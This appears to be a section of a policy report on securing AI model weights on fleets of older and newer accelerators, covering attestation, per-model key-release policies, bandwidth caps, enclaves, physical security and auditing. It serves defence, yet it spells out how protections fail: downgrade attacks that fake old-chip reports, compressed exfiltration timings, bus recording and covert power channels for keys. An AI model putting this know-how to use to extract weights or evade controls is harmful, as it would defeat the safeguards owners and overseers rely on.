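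If a device fails one of the specification's requirements, the independent reviewer records whether it is secure despite the gap, according to Semiconductor Engineering. A reviewer could reasonably judge an accelerator with older boot code secure in 2026 but not several years later. A buyer should ask how long the reviewer expects the judgment to hold and compare the answer with the chip's planned retirement date.

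## What attestation shows in a fleet of mixed ages

A company with several generations of accelerators trusts some less than others because they lack security features or have known flaws. When a server requests a model's weights, the company's software must decide whether to release them. Attestation provides evidence for that decision, but older chips provide less of it.

### From a signed report to a decryption key

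*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes three roles in attestation, using terms from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The attester is the server that has to prove its state, the verifier checks the server's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. Here the relying party is the owner of the weights, whose key service holds the decryption key.

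On a server with a suitable CPU and NVIDIA GPUs in protected mode, a typical exchange has six steps:

1. As the server starts, each GPU records fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The CPU records fingerprints of the confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key service for the key to the weights. The key service replies with a random number.
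3. Each GPU signs its fingerprints and the random number with the private key that NVIDIA fused into it at manufacture. The CPU signs a report that covers the virtual machine and its new public key. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
4. The verifier checks the signatures, any revocation and the fingerprints.
5. The key service applies the owner's policy to the verifier's result. The policy might require certain chip models, a minimum firmware version and one particular machine image.
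6. If the server meets the policy, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine can decrypt the message, so an insider who records it gains nothing.

NVIDIA runs one attestation verifier, and Intel offers another that checks a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs in one procedure. Intel lists the H100 and the B200 as supported (Intel, 2026). The TEE.fail experiments showed that checking the virtual machine's and the GPU's reports together does not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same server.

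The verifier checks only that a chip matches what its manufacturer approved. An H100 server and a B300 server can both pass, although only the B300s encrypt traffic between chips. A model owner whose policy requires only a pass therefore treats the two servers the same. To keep a model off servers with unencrypted links, the owner has to name the acceptable chips in the policy.

According to NVIDIA, servers normally go through this exchange once, at start-up, so it does not slow individual requests. The model may then run for months. If NVIDIA withdraws a firmware version during that time, the key service can refuse the server's next request for a key, but the weights are already in the GPUs' memory. An owner can limit the delay before the withdrawal takes effect by restarting servers on a schedule. A two-hour restart every week would use a little over 1% of each server's time.

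### Chips that can prove less

A chip may refuse to run doctored firmware and still be unable to prove this to anyone. Ruiloba Portilla explains that secure boot and remote attestation need different keys. Secure boot needs only the manufacturer's public key, which is not secret but must be protected from overwriting. Remote attestation needs a private key belonging to the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the chip's reports. The owner of an old accelerator with secure boot can therefore have good reason to believe that its firmware is genuine, but a developer renting it from another country has to take the owner's word for it.

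Some chips can attest their firmware while their other protections are off. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a GPU monitoring service, checks Blackwell GPUs in this state. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but an administrator on the host can still read everything in its memory. An owner who released a key on that evidence would be protected against fake chips and altered firmware, but hardly at all against an insider.

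| Server | What a valid report can show | What the weights' owner has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| B300s in protected mode, with a TEE in the CPU | Genuine chips, approved firmware, protections on, approved virtual machine | That nobody has attached a device to the host's memory or opened a GPU's package |
| H100s in protected mode, with a TEE in the CPU | The same | The same, and that nobody is recording the links between the GPUs |
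| Blackwell GPUs with protections off | Genuine chips, approved firmware | The host's software and everyone who administers it |
| Old accelerators in a host that can attest | Approved software on the host | The accelerators' identity and firmware |
| Old accelerators in an ordinary host | Nothing | Everything |

Amazon's servers with first-generation Inferentia chips combine an old accelerator with a host that can attest. An attestation report from such a server has some value, because most insiders would attack through the host's software. But the report covers only the host, so a policy should not count it as evidence about the accelerator.

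### Jobs that span several servers

A job spread over linked accelerators has only the protections that all of them share. The accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results and, in training, updates to the weights. If one server in the job lets its administrator read GPU memory, that person can read that server's part of the model and everything the other servers send to it. The other servers' protections still keep the administrator out of their memory, but they do not cover data after it has been sent.

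NVIDIA's confidential containers do not support protecting only some of the GPUs in a server. The operator must set every GPU on the host for confidential computing and assign them all to one protected virtual machine. The server is therefore the smallest unit an operator can switch to confidential computing, and a company cannot use two GPUs of an eight-GPU server for ordinary work while the other six hold valuable weights.

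When a job runs on many servers, controlling which ones receive the key is not enough. The key service can refuse to send the key to an unprotected server, but a protected server that already has the weights could still send data to the unprotected one if the job's software accepts it as a member. The servers therefore have to check one another too. A 64-server job has 2,016 pairs to check, so it is simpler for the key service to give each approved server a short-lived credential that the others require before they connect.

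Suppose 90% of a company's servers are protected and a scheduler without these checks picks 64 servers at random for a job. The chance that all 64 are protected is 0.9^64, or about one in 850. Even a 50% chance would require protecting 98.9% of the servers. These percentages are shares of servers, and a fleet with 90% of its capacity protected has protected fewer than 90% of its servers.

Real schedulers do much better than this because they normally put a large job on neighbouring servers of the same type. A job that mixed fast and slow chips would run at the speed of the slow ones. A job can still end up on unprotected servers if hardware fails during a long run and the scheduler replaces it with whatever is free. If the scheduler replaced 30 servers at random, the chance that all 30 replacements were protected would be about 4%.

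Unprotected servers can together expose a whole large model, even though each holds only a small part that is of little use to a thief, because companies run many copies of a popular model. Suppose a company runs 20 copies, each split in the same way over eight servers, and 10% of the servers are unprotected. With random placement, any given part of the model has an 88% chance of being on at least one unprotected server. The chance that the unprotected servers hold all eight parts between them is about 35%, and it rises to 96% with 50 copies. The thief would need control of all the unprotected servers, which is plausible for an insider who administers them.

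### A fleet in three tiers

The capacity a company loses by keeping weights off chips with weaker security depends on the mix of GPUs in its fleet. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs, all in eight-GPU servers, and that the servers whose GPUs support confidential computing also have suitable Intel or AMD processors. The capacity figures use Epoch AI's conversion, which counts a Blackwell GPU as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as a third of an H100.

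| Tier | GPUs | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Part of total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top: Blackwell, with encrypted links between GPUs | 30,000 | 75,000 | 57% |
| Middle: Hopper, with protected memory but unencrypted links | 50,000 | 50,000 | 38% |
| Bottom: Ampere, without confidential computing | 20,000 | 6,700 | 5% |

If the company allows its most valuable model only on the top tier, it rules out 70% of its GPUs and 43% of its capacity for that model. If it also accepts Hopper, it rules out only 5%. Most of the lost capacity therefore comes from requiring encrypted links. An owner mainly worried about remote intruders could reasonably accept the middle tier, because recording NVLink traffic requires physical access to the server.

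The excluded chips can still run other models. If the valuable model needs 40% of the company's capacity, it fits easily into the top tier, and the rule costs almost nothing. If it needs 70%, the top tier falls short by about 17,000 H100-equivalents. The company would then have to buy about 6,900 more Blackwell GPUs, for around $200 million at $30,000 each, or serve fewer users.

Both figures could be worse in practice. For a chat service, the middle tier may provide more than 38% of capacity, because Hopper probably performs better at inference than its rated capacity would imply. The top tier would also shrink to only 38% of capacity if 10,000 of the Blackwell GPUs were in Grace racks, whose CPUs have no TEE.

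Growth quickly reduces the lower tiers' combined share of capacity. If the company's capacity grew 2.3-fold in the next year, with all the new chips in the top tier and no retirements, that share would fall from 43% to 19%.

### Four ways to run a mixed fleet

A company can respond to a mixed fleet in four main ways. The table applies them to the example.

| Approach | Capacity open to the most valuable model | Main drawback |
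|---|---|---|
| Separate pools | 57% | Idle capacity in one pool cannot help the other |
| One policy that every chip can meet | 100% | The key goes to chips that can prove nothing |
| A minimum for each model | 57%, or 95% if Hopper is acceptable | Every copy of a model needs the right label |
| Early retirement of Ampere | 95%, if Hopper is acceptable | The company gives up 5% of its capacity |

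Separate pools are the easiest to understand and inspect. The company puts its top-tier servers on their own network, keeps the valuable weights there, and runs everything else elsewhere. The Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft are a strict version of this, and Thiergart and colleagues also put fine-tuning and interpretability research inside them. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, which is awkward for a company whose newest chips are spread over several sites.

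A single policy that every chip can meet is the simplest to run, and a company may end up with one by default. Engineers maintain one machine image and one set of rules, and any job can run on any server. But the policy can't require more of a Blackwell server than of an Ampere one, so the company pays for confidential computing on 80% of its GPUs and gets no assurance from it. This approach is reasonable only for models whose weights are already public or have little value.

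With per-model minimums, the key service keeps a separate rule for each model. The rule might require a Blackwell chip with protections on for the best model, allow any chip that can attest for an older one, and set no requirement for a public one. The company can then run lesser models on spare top-tier capacity at night, which fixed pools prevent. OPAQUE's system, described earlier, releases keys this way.

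Per-model minimums are weakest when models are copied. Training runs write checkpoints, engineers make fine-tuned versions, and each new file needs a key with a rule at least as strict as the original's. If someone encrypts a checkpoint with the key for an experimental project, any server cleared for that project can open it, and no attestation check will fail. The company can reduce this risk by having the protected virtual machine, rather than an engineer, choose the key.

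Retiring the A100s early gives up 5% of the example fleet's capacity, but every remaining GPU can then attest, so the key service can refuse any server that sends no GPU report. Retiring Hopper as well would give up 43%, which few companies would accept while they can sell every hour of computing time.

For most companies with valuable weights, it is probably best to set a minimum level of hardware security for each model and keep a separate pool of accelerators for the few models that would do the most harm if stolen. Retiring the oldest generation early makes sense once it provides only a few per cent of total capacity, because those chips are the main reason for exceptions.

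### Exceptions for old chips

Ampere GPUs cannot attest, so a key service might skip the GPU check for servers that contain them. An intruder who controls the host of a Blackwell server could then suppress the GPU's report, claim that the server contains Ampere A100s, and obtain the key. The key service relies on the server to identify its GPUs, so it receives exactly what an honest old server would send.

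Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, after similar attacks on internet protocols in which an intruder makes two computers use an older, weaker form of encryption. Because this attack is possible, the exception weakens the policy for every server in the fleet, including those with the best chips.

The company can close this gap by attaching exceptions to models instead of machines. It can safely allow a public model to run anywhere, because an intruder who abuses that rule gains nothing of value. Allowing certain machines to receive any model, however, exposes every model the company runs on them. If a sensitive model has to run on old chips for a time, the exception should name the model and the individual servers, and should end on a fixed date.

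Naming individual servers works only if the key service can identify them. An A100 cannot prove its identity, so the service has to rely on the host, ideally through a signing key in the host's security chip. If the host has no such key, the service may have to rely on a network address or a password, which an insider can copy.

Exceptions also accumulate. When a strict verifier rejects healthy servers, as happened with some Hopper GPUs that had a disabled memory channel, a busy team may add an exception and forget to remove it. In the example fleet, the Ampere GPUs fill 2,500 servers, too many for anyone to remember why each is on a list. The SL5 draft would require two people to approve critical operations that involve the most sensitive models. Treating a change to the key-release policy as one of these operations would be sensible, because an insider who can edit the policy without a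 second person's approval does not need to attack a chip.

### Location checks on NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA's location software, which doesn't directly protect weights, shows how support can vary between chip generations. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know whether chips sold elsewhere have been smuggled there. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025, describes how the software estimates a chip's position from its communication with NVIDIA's servers.

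Timing a chip's reply gives only an upper limit on its distance from the server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A slow reply shows little, because a busy network also causes delays. The method therefore works best when a chip is close to one of the servers timing it.

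An NVIDIA official told Reuters that the feature would come first to Blackwell, which has more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere, and that NVIDIA was examining options for those older chips. NVIDIA's general release announcement lists Fleet Intelligence support for Vera Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, but attestation only for Vera Rubin and Blackwell. Ampere is not listed. NVIDIA's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, says this attestation applies only to systems with confidential computing turned off.

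A Hopper H100 in protected mode can produce a signed report that Intel's verifier accepts, so missing circuits alone don't explain why Fleet Intelligence lacks support for Hopper. NVIDIA might add it later, or might decide that a generation it has almost stopped selling is not worth the work.

Without attestation, a location estimate depends on the operator's honesty. The customer installs the monitoring program, and its source code is public. A dishonest operator could in principle run an altered copy on a computer in an approved country and report the serial numbers of chips that are somewhere else. A signed reply from the chip would make this much harder.

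Participation was also voluntary at first, so an operator with something to hide could decline, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. NVIDIA then began to require the software from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

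On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require all neoclouds outside the US, meaning cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will keep checking chips at customers' sites. That is little more than 1% of the 7.7 million or so data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA delivered outside China from 2022 to October 2025. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has given no start date. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the software's location readings are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

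A location estimate accurate to 20 miles is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China. It cannot identify the building, so an owner of model weights who wants to release a key only to a particular data centre would need other evidence, such as a list of the CPUs installed there.

### What an outsider can conclude

Governments and auditors want to use attestation to check what AI companies claim about their chips. Ruiloba Portilla argues that a company could share the results of integrity checks with a regulator without exposing its models or its users' data. A valid report from a chip in protected mode is good evidence that a genuine chip was in a known state at a certain time, assuming nobody has stolen the chip's key.

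Claims about a whole company are much harder to support. Suppose a company tells an auditor that its best model runs only on protected servers. It can show a log in which every key release followed a successful check, but the log covers only copies that went through the key service. Because the company trained the model itself, it could also have an unencrypted copy from before the policy began or from a training run on older chips, and the log would not show it. The auditor would have to interview staff and search storage systems to gain any confidence that no such copy exists.

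An auditor also learns nothing from a missing report when the chip is old. An A100 sends no report whether it is doing permitted work, sitting in a warehouse or training a secret model. In the example fleet, an auditor who relied on Fleet Intelligence would get signed reports from at most the 30,000 Blackwell GPUs and none from the other 70,000, even if the company were honest. A dishonest company could list 1,000 of its Blackwell GPUs as Hoppers, and the auditor could not tell from the reports.

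Sales records would help, because NVIDIA knows which models it sold to whom, but resales soon make them incomplete. The auditor could also inspect a random sample of the chips that send no reports. The auditor would have to examine about 210 GPUs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 mislabelled ones among 70,000. This would take a few days at a single site but would be much harder if the chips were spread across several countries.

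The inspectors would also have to choose the chips themselves and arrive at short notice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, criticizes a US bill on this point. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" audits at the customer's site, and an operator who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

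That bill would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips abroad and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

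The bill text that Rehman quotes deals with old chips by letting the tracking mechanism be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an audit. The mechanism has to use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. A chip without an identity key could therefore comply through inspections. The requirement would apply to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out older chips that stay where they are.

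Other kinds of evidence depend less on a chip's age. Ruiloba Portilla describes a method in which an auditor re-runs randomly chosen pieces of a training run on trusted chips and checks that the results match, so the chips under audit need no security features. But small hardware differences can make the results differ even when the company is honest, and the method covers only work that the company has declared. Sensors that measure power use could detect undeclared work on chips of any generation, though with large margins of error. No single method in Ruiloba Portilla's survey gives complete assurance, so an auditor would need several.

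Auditors also lack an agreed checklist. A NIST workshop in July 2026 had separate talks on the SL5 draft, RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from NIST's own AI centre (NIST, 2026). Until one of these becomes the norm, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same mixed fleet, depending on whether they counted a Hopper server as protected.

A missing report becomes useful evidence once every chip in a fleet can attest and the operator is required to make it do so. Then a missing report means that either the chip is faulty or the operator is hiding something, and an inspector has a short list of machines to visit. The last A100s should be gone by about 2029, but if Hopper GPUs can attest only in protected mode, which many of their hosts do not support, an auditor may have to wait until the last Hoppers retire, around 2031.

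## Protecting older chips from outside

Operators can better protect the weights on old accelerators without replacing the chips. They can limit how fast data leaves the building, control which programs run on the hosts, and restrict physical access to the racks. Most of these measures work for chips of any age.

### A cap on outgoing data

Model weights are large, and a thief working over a network has to send all of them out. If the only connection out of a secure area is slow, the theft takes a long time even if the thief controls every machine inside. Sending one terabyte takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

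| What the thief sends | At 10 MB per second | At 1 MB per second | At 100 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at 8 bits each (1 TB) | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| The same weights at 4 bits (500 GB) | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| The same weights at 2 bits (250 GB) | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 80 billion weights at 8 bits (80 GB) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |

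A company could set the bandwidth limit with a firewall rule, but anyone who gains administrator rights on the firewall can raise it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. The first Ethernet links, for example, could not carry more than 1.25 MB per second, whatever their settings. A hardware limit also slows hidden methods, such as disguising weights as ordinary model answers, as long as the data has to use the same link.

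The cap applies only to outgoing data, so training data can still arrive quickly. Ordinary network connections send back small acknowledgements for the data they receive, and at high speeds these could fill a very slow outgoing link. A data diode avoids this because nothing travels back through it.

Every network connection out of the data centre needs a limit on outgoing data, including the separate network for the management controllers. Many AI data centres also have data transfer nodes, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as gateways for moving data quickly to and from outside storage. If a company forgot to limit one that runs at 10 gigabytes per second, 1 TB could leave in less than two minutes.

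### How much data a service has to send

The cap also slows legitimate traffic. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, and each token takes up about four bytes. Each conversation needs 200 bytes per second, so a 1 MB per second link can carry 5,000 conversations at once. That may be enough for a company's own researchers.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the secure area. The company can keep the model's reasoning inside and send out only the final answers, or it can have the protected model plan an experiment and let a less capable model outside carry it out. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, keeping them inside means 5,000 conversations need only 100 kB per second, and stealing 1 TB at that rate takes 116 days instead of 12.

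A public chat service needs far more bandwidth. With 500,000 conversations at once, it sends 100 MB per second, and a thief who took over the whole link could steal 1 TB in under three hours. The operator would notice if the service stopped, so the thief might take only a tenth of the link, and the theft would then last about 28 hours.

Dividing the service among 50 sites lowers each site's traffic to 2 MB per second, so copying the weights from one site takes about six days. But every site has the same weights, so a thief who controlled all 50 could take a different part from each and again finish in under three hours. A company therefore has to add up the outgoing capacity of every site that holds a copy.

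Video is even harder to accommodate. One high-definition stream can use more than half a megabyte per second, so a cap that allowed a popular video service would give almost no protection. The SL5 task force's draft avoids the problem by keeping publicly accessible systems off the protected network.

### When slow theft still succeeds

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the transfer time, often with only a small loss of quality. At 2 bits the loss is usually larger, though a degraded copy of a leading model may still be useful.

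A bandwidth cap protects smaller models less. At 1 MB per second, a thief can take a model with 80 billion weights in less than a day. Companies often build small models to serve many users cheaply, so the models that need the lowest caps may also need the most bandwidth.

Delay helps only if the company notices the theft before it ends. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or years. Stretching the theft of 1 TB over two years would require a limit of about 16 kB per second, enough for roughly 80 conversations at once. The stolen model would be two years old by then, so a company that replaces its best model every year might accept a limit twice as high.

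A cap on outgoing data does not protect encryption keys, because they are so small. Malicious software that sent 100 bits a second by varying a server's power use would need about 2,500 years to send 1 TB but less than three seconds to send a 256-bit key. If the company keeps an encrypted copy of the weights in storage outside the cap, a thief with the key can take that copy at full speed, so the cap has to cover encrypted copies as well.

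A thief inside the building can also avoid the network by carrying data out on a pocket-sized drive that holds several terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving large files between sites on encrypted drives, so a company following their draft has to track its drives as carefully as its network traffic.

Other thieves may not need the weights. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The answers leave through the permitted link, and no feature of the accelerator prevents this either. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging questions and answers so operators can spot suspicious patterns.

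### What companies and standards bodies have done

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. It also recommended strengthening the interfaces through which staff and customers use a model, so that no one could extract the weights through them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth, introduced with the Claude Opus 4 model among more than 100 new security measures, but gives no figure for them. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal a model's weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits also made its engineers find out how data was leaving their systems, which helped them detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic said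 it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals, corporate spies and many insiders. They are not designed to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders, such as administrators, who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

Another difficulty is that AI developers rent much of their capacity. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that the corporate spies covered by the policy's security standards must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic says that partners that run its models must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. But a developer that rents capacity still depends on the provider to install a cap on the building and keep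 it in place.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the limits have changed since 2025. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details, partly to avoid revealing current protections to attackers. A hardware cap would still work if attackers knew what speed it allowed, though they could then plan around it.

Thiergart and colleagues go further than Anthropic by requiring a hardware cap, but they have not settled on a speed either and list the exact thresholds as an open question. They want each company to base the speed on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

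The NIST draft of July 2026 is much milder. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security AI data centres can limit the speed of their gateways, without recommending this for everyone. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts, so a final version could affect operators more than a voluntary document normally would.

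### Enclaves and approved code

A cap on outbound data is less disruptive if it applies only to the machines that need the model weights, as in the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves. An operator can put old accelerators behind the same kind of boundary as new ones, though the draft would still require more secure chips inside it.

The boundary is also the most practical place to check traffic. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the networks between accelerators have no points where an operator can inspect or block data. Office monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic in a training cluster.

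Enclaves make it harder to train one model at several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train together. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Even two sites exchanging only 1 TB of updates a day would need to average about 12 MB per second, far more than a strict cap allows. The task force speculates that some forms of training could exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives.

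Inside an enclave, the operator can block any program that is not on an approved list, so an intruder with a stolen password cannot install a tool that copies memory. Anthropic uses such a list on its employees' computers, where it blocks simpler malicious software. A host in the enclave can also check the programs it sends to the accelerators, which is useful for old accelerators that would run any program they received.

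An intruder can still misuse an approved program. For example, backup software has to read the weights and send them somewhere, and an intruder who changes its settings might redirect them. Anyone who takes control of the host's operating system can also switch off the list of approved programs, unless separate hardware enforces it.

### The host and added hardware

Most protections for old accelerators depend on the host, so the operator should make the host as hard to take over as possible. The operator can check the host's firmware at every boot and remove administrator logins, as Google and Amazon do on some of their servers.

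The management controller needs particular attention because, as Guo and Tomlinson warn, an attacker who takes it over can put malicious code into the firmware that starts the operating system. That code survives even if the operator reinstalls the operating system and replaces the disks. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as one of an organisation's most sensitive systems, because an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster. Operators can isolate this network and restrict who may log in without buying new accelerators.

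An operator can also add a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. If the operator prevents the host from changing the card's configuration, the card can encrypt traffic between servers and enforce network rules even after an intruder takes over the host. Amazon's Nitro cards do similar work. On some server designs, the management controller is on a removable module, which the operator can replace with one that has a better root of trust.

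Added hardware has its own firmware, which the operator also has to trust and update. Because a DPU sits between the server and the network, it can control traffic between them, but it cannot stop the host from reading an old accelerator's memory.

### Locked rooms and shielded racks

The task force bases its physical rules on those for rooms where US agencies handle top-secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the sensitive material. The rules forbid wireless devices, and any cable that runs from an enclave out of the protected zone must pass through a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if its traffic is encrypted.

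Shielded racks mainly protect keys and other small secrets, because stealing a whole model through a server's radio signals would normally take far too long. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data-centre standards outside classified settings rarely require enough protection against such signals.

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. If separate racks are enough, an operator may be able to enclose older servers where they stand, provided that power and cooling can pass through the shielding. If enclaves need their own buildings, the operator has to move the servers or wait for construction.

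### What each attacker can still do

| Way to take the weights | Measures outside the accelerator | Features of the accelerator and host CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Send them over the network | A cap slows the theft | Isolation can keep the thief from reading them |
| Read accelerator memory from the host | Approved code and fewer logins make this harder | Isolation blocks it |
| Carry out a copy on a drive | Searches and two-person rules | The copy stays encrypted if only attested servers receive the key |
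| Record the bus or the links between accelerators | Guards and locked racks | Encryption makes the recording useless |
| Open an accelerator's package | Guards and locked racks | Little protection on current chips |

Outside measures work best against remote intruders. Someone who takes over an A100 server in an enclave can read the weights but still has to send them out through the slow link. The link's bandwidth cap would also slow a thief who found a flaw in the isolation of newer chips.

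Insiders are harder to stop with protections outside the chip. Anthropic requires an employee who wants access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An administrator who can replace the host's firmware can bypass these checks, because the host can read an older accelerator's memory directly. Allowing fewer logins to the host makes this less likely, but once an intruder controls the host, only circuits in the accelerator can stop the host from reading the memory.

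A state with physical access can copy a model without using the network. Suppose a company spreads a 1 TB model over sixteen GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. About 63 GB crosses each GPU's bus as the model loads, which would fit on a memory card inside a recording device. Guards have to stop the attacker from installing the devices or coming back to collect them. If the devices were planted before delivery, the cap and the shielding make it harder for them to send the data out.

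Encrypting the bus would make recorded traffic useless. Links between accelerators need the same protection, but an operator cannot add it with an external box because the links run directly between chips at very high speed. An H100 server therefore has this gap too, and its owner can only restrict physical access to it.

Developers that rent servers also have trouble checking outside measures, such as a cap, because they are not on site. A developer could ask the provider to send a file of random numbers out of the enclave and time the transfer. The NIST control that the task force adapts for its cap includes regular tests of this kind. Each test covers only one route on one day, whereas a chip that supports attestation can produce a new signed report whenever the developer asks.

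### How long each measure takes

Network limits are the quickest protection to add. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next leading model, and it announced them in May. Some of the work predated that decision, since outside auditors had already reviewed an early design. A first limit therefore seems to take months, but lowering it takes longer because engineers have to find and reduce each legitimate flow of data.

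Introducing an approved-code list could take months for an inference service whose software rarely changes. Researchers who write new programs every day would need much longer to adapt. The time needed to install new hosts and network cards depends on suppliers and on how many servers the operator can take out of use at once, but neither has to wait for a new accelerator design.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that secure buildings take years to construct. In the earlier example of two companies that recognise a need in January 2027, the new chips arrive in 2029 or 2030. A first network cap could be working by the end of 2027, but a shielded building that takes three years would not open until 2030. Companies that need protection from a state with physical access may wait as long for the building as for the chips, unless they can move their older servers into an existing secure site.
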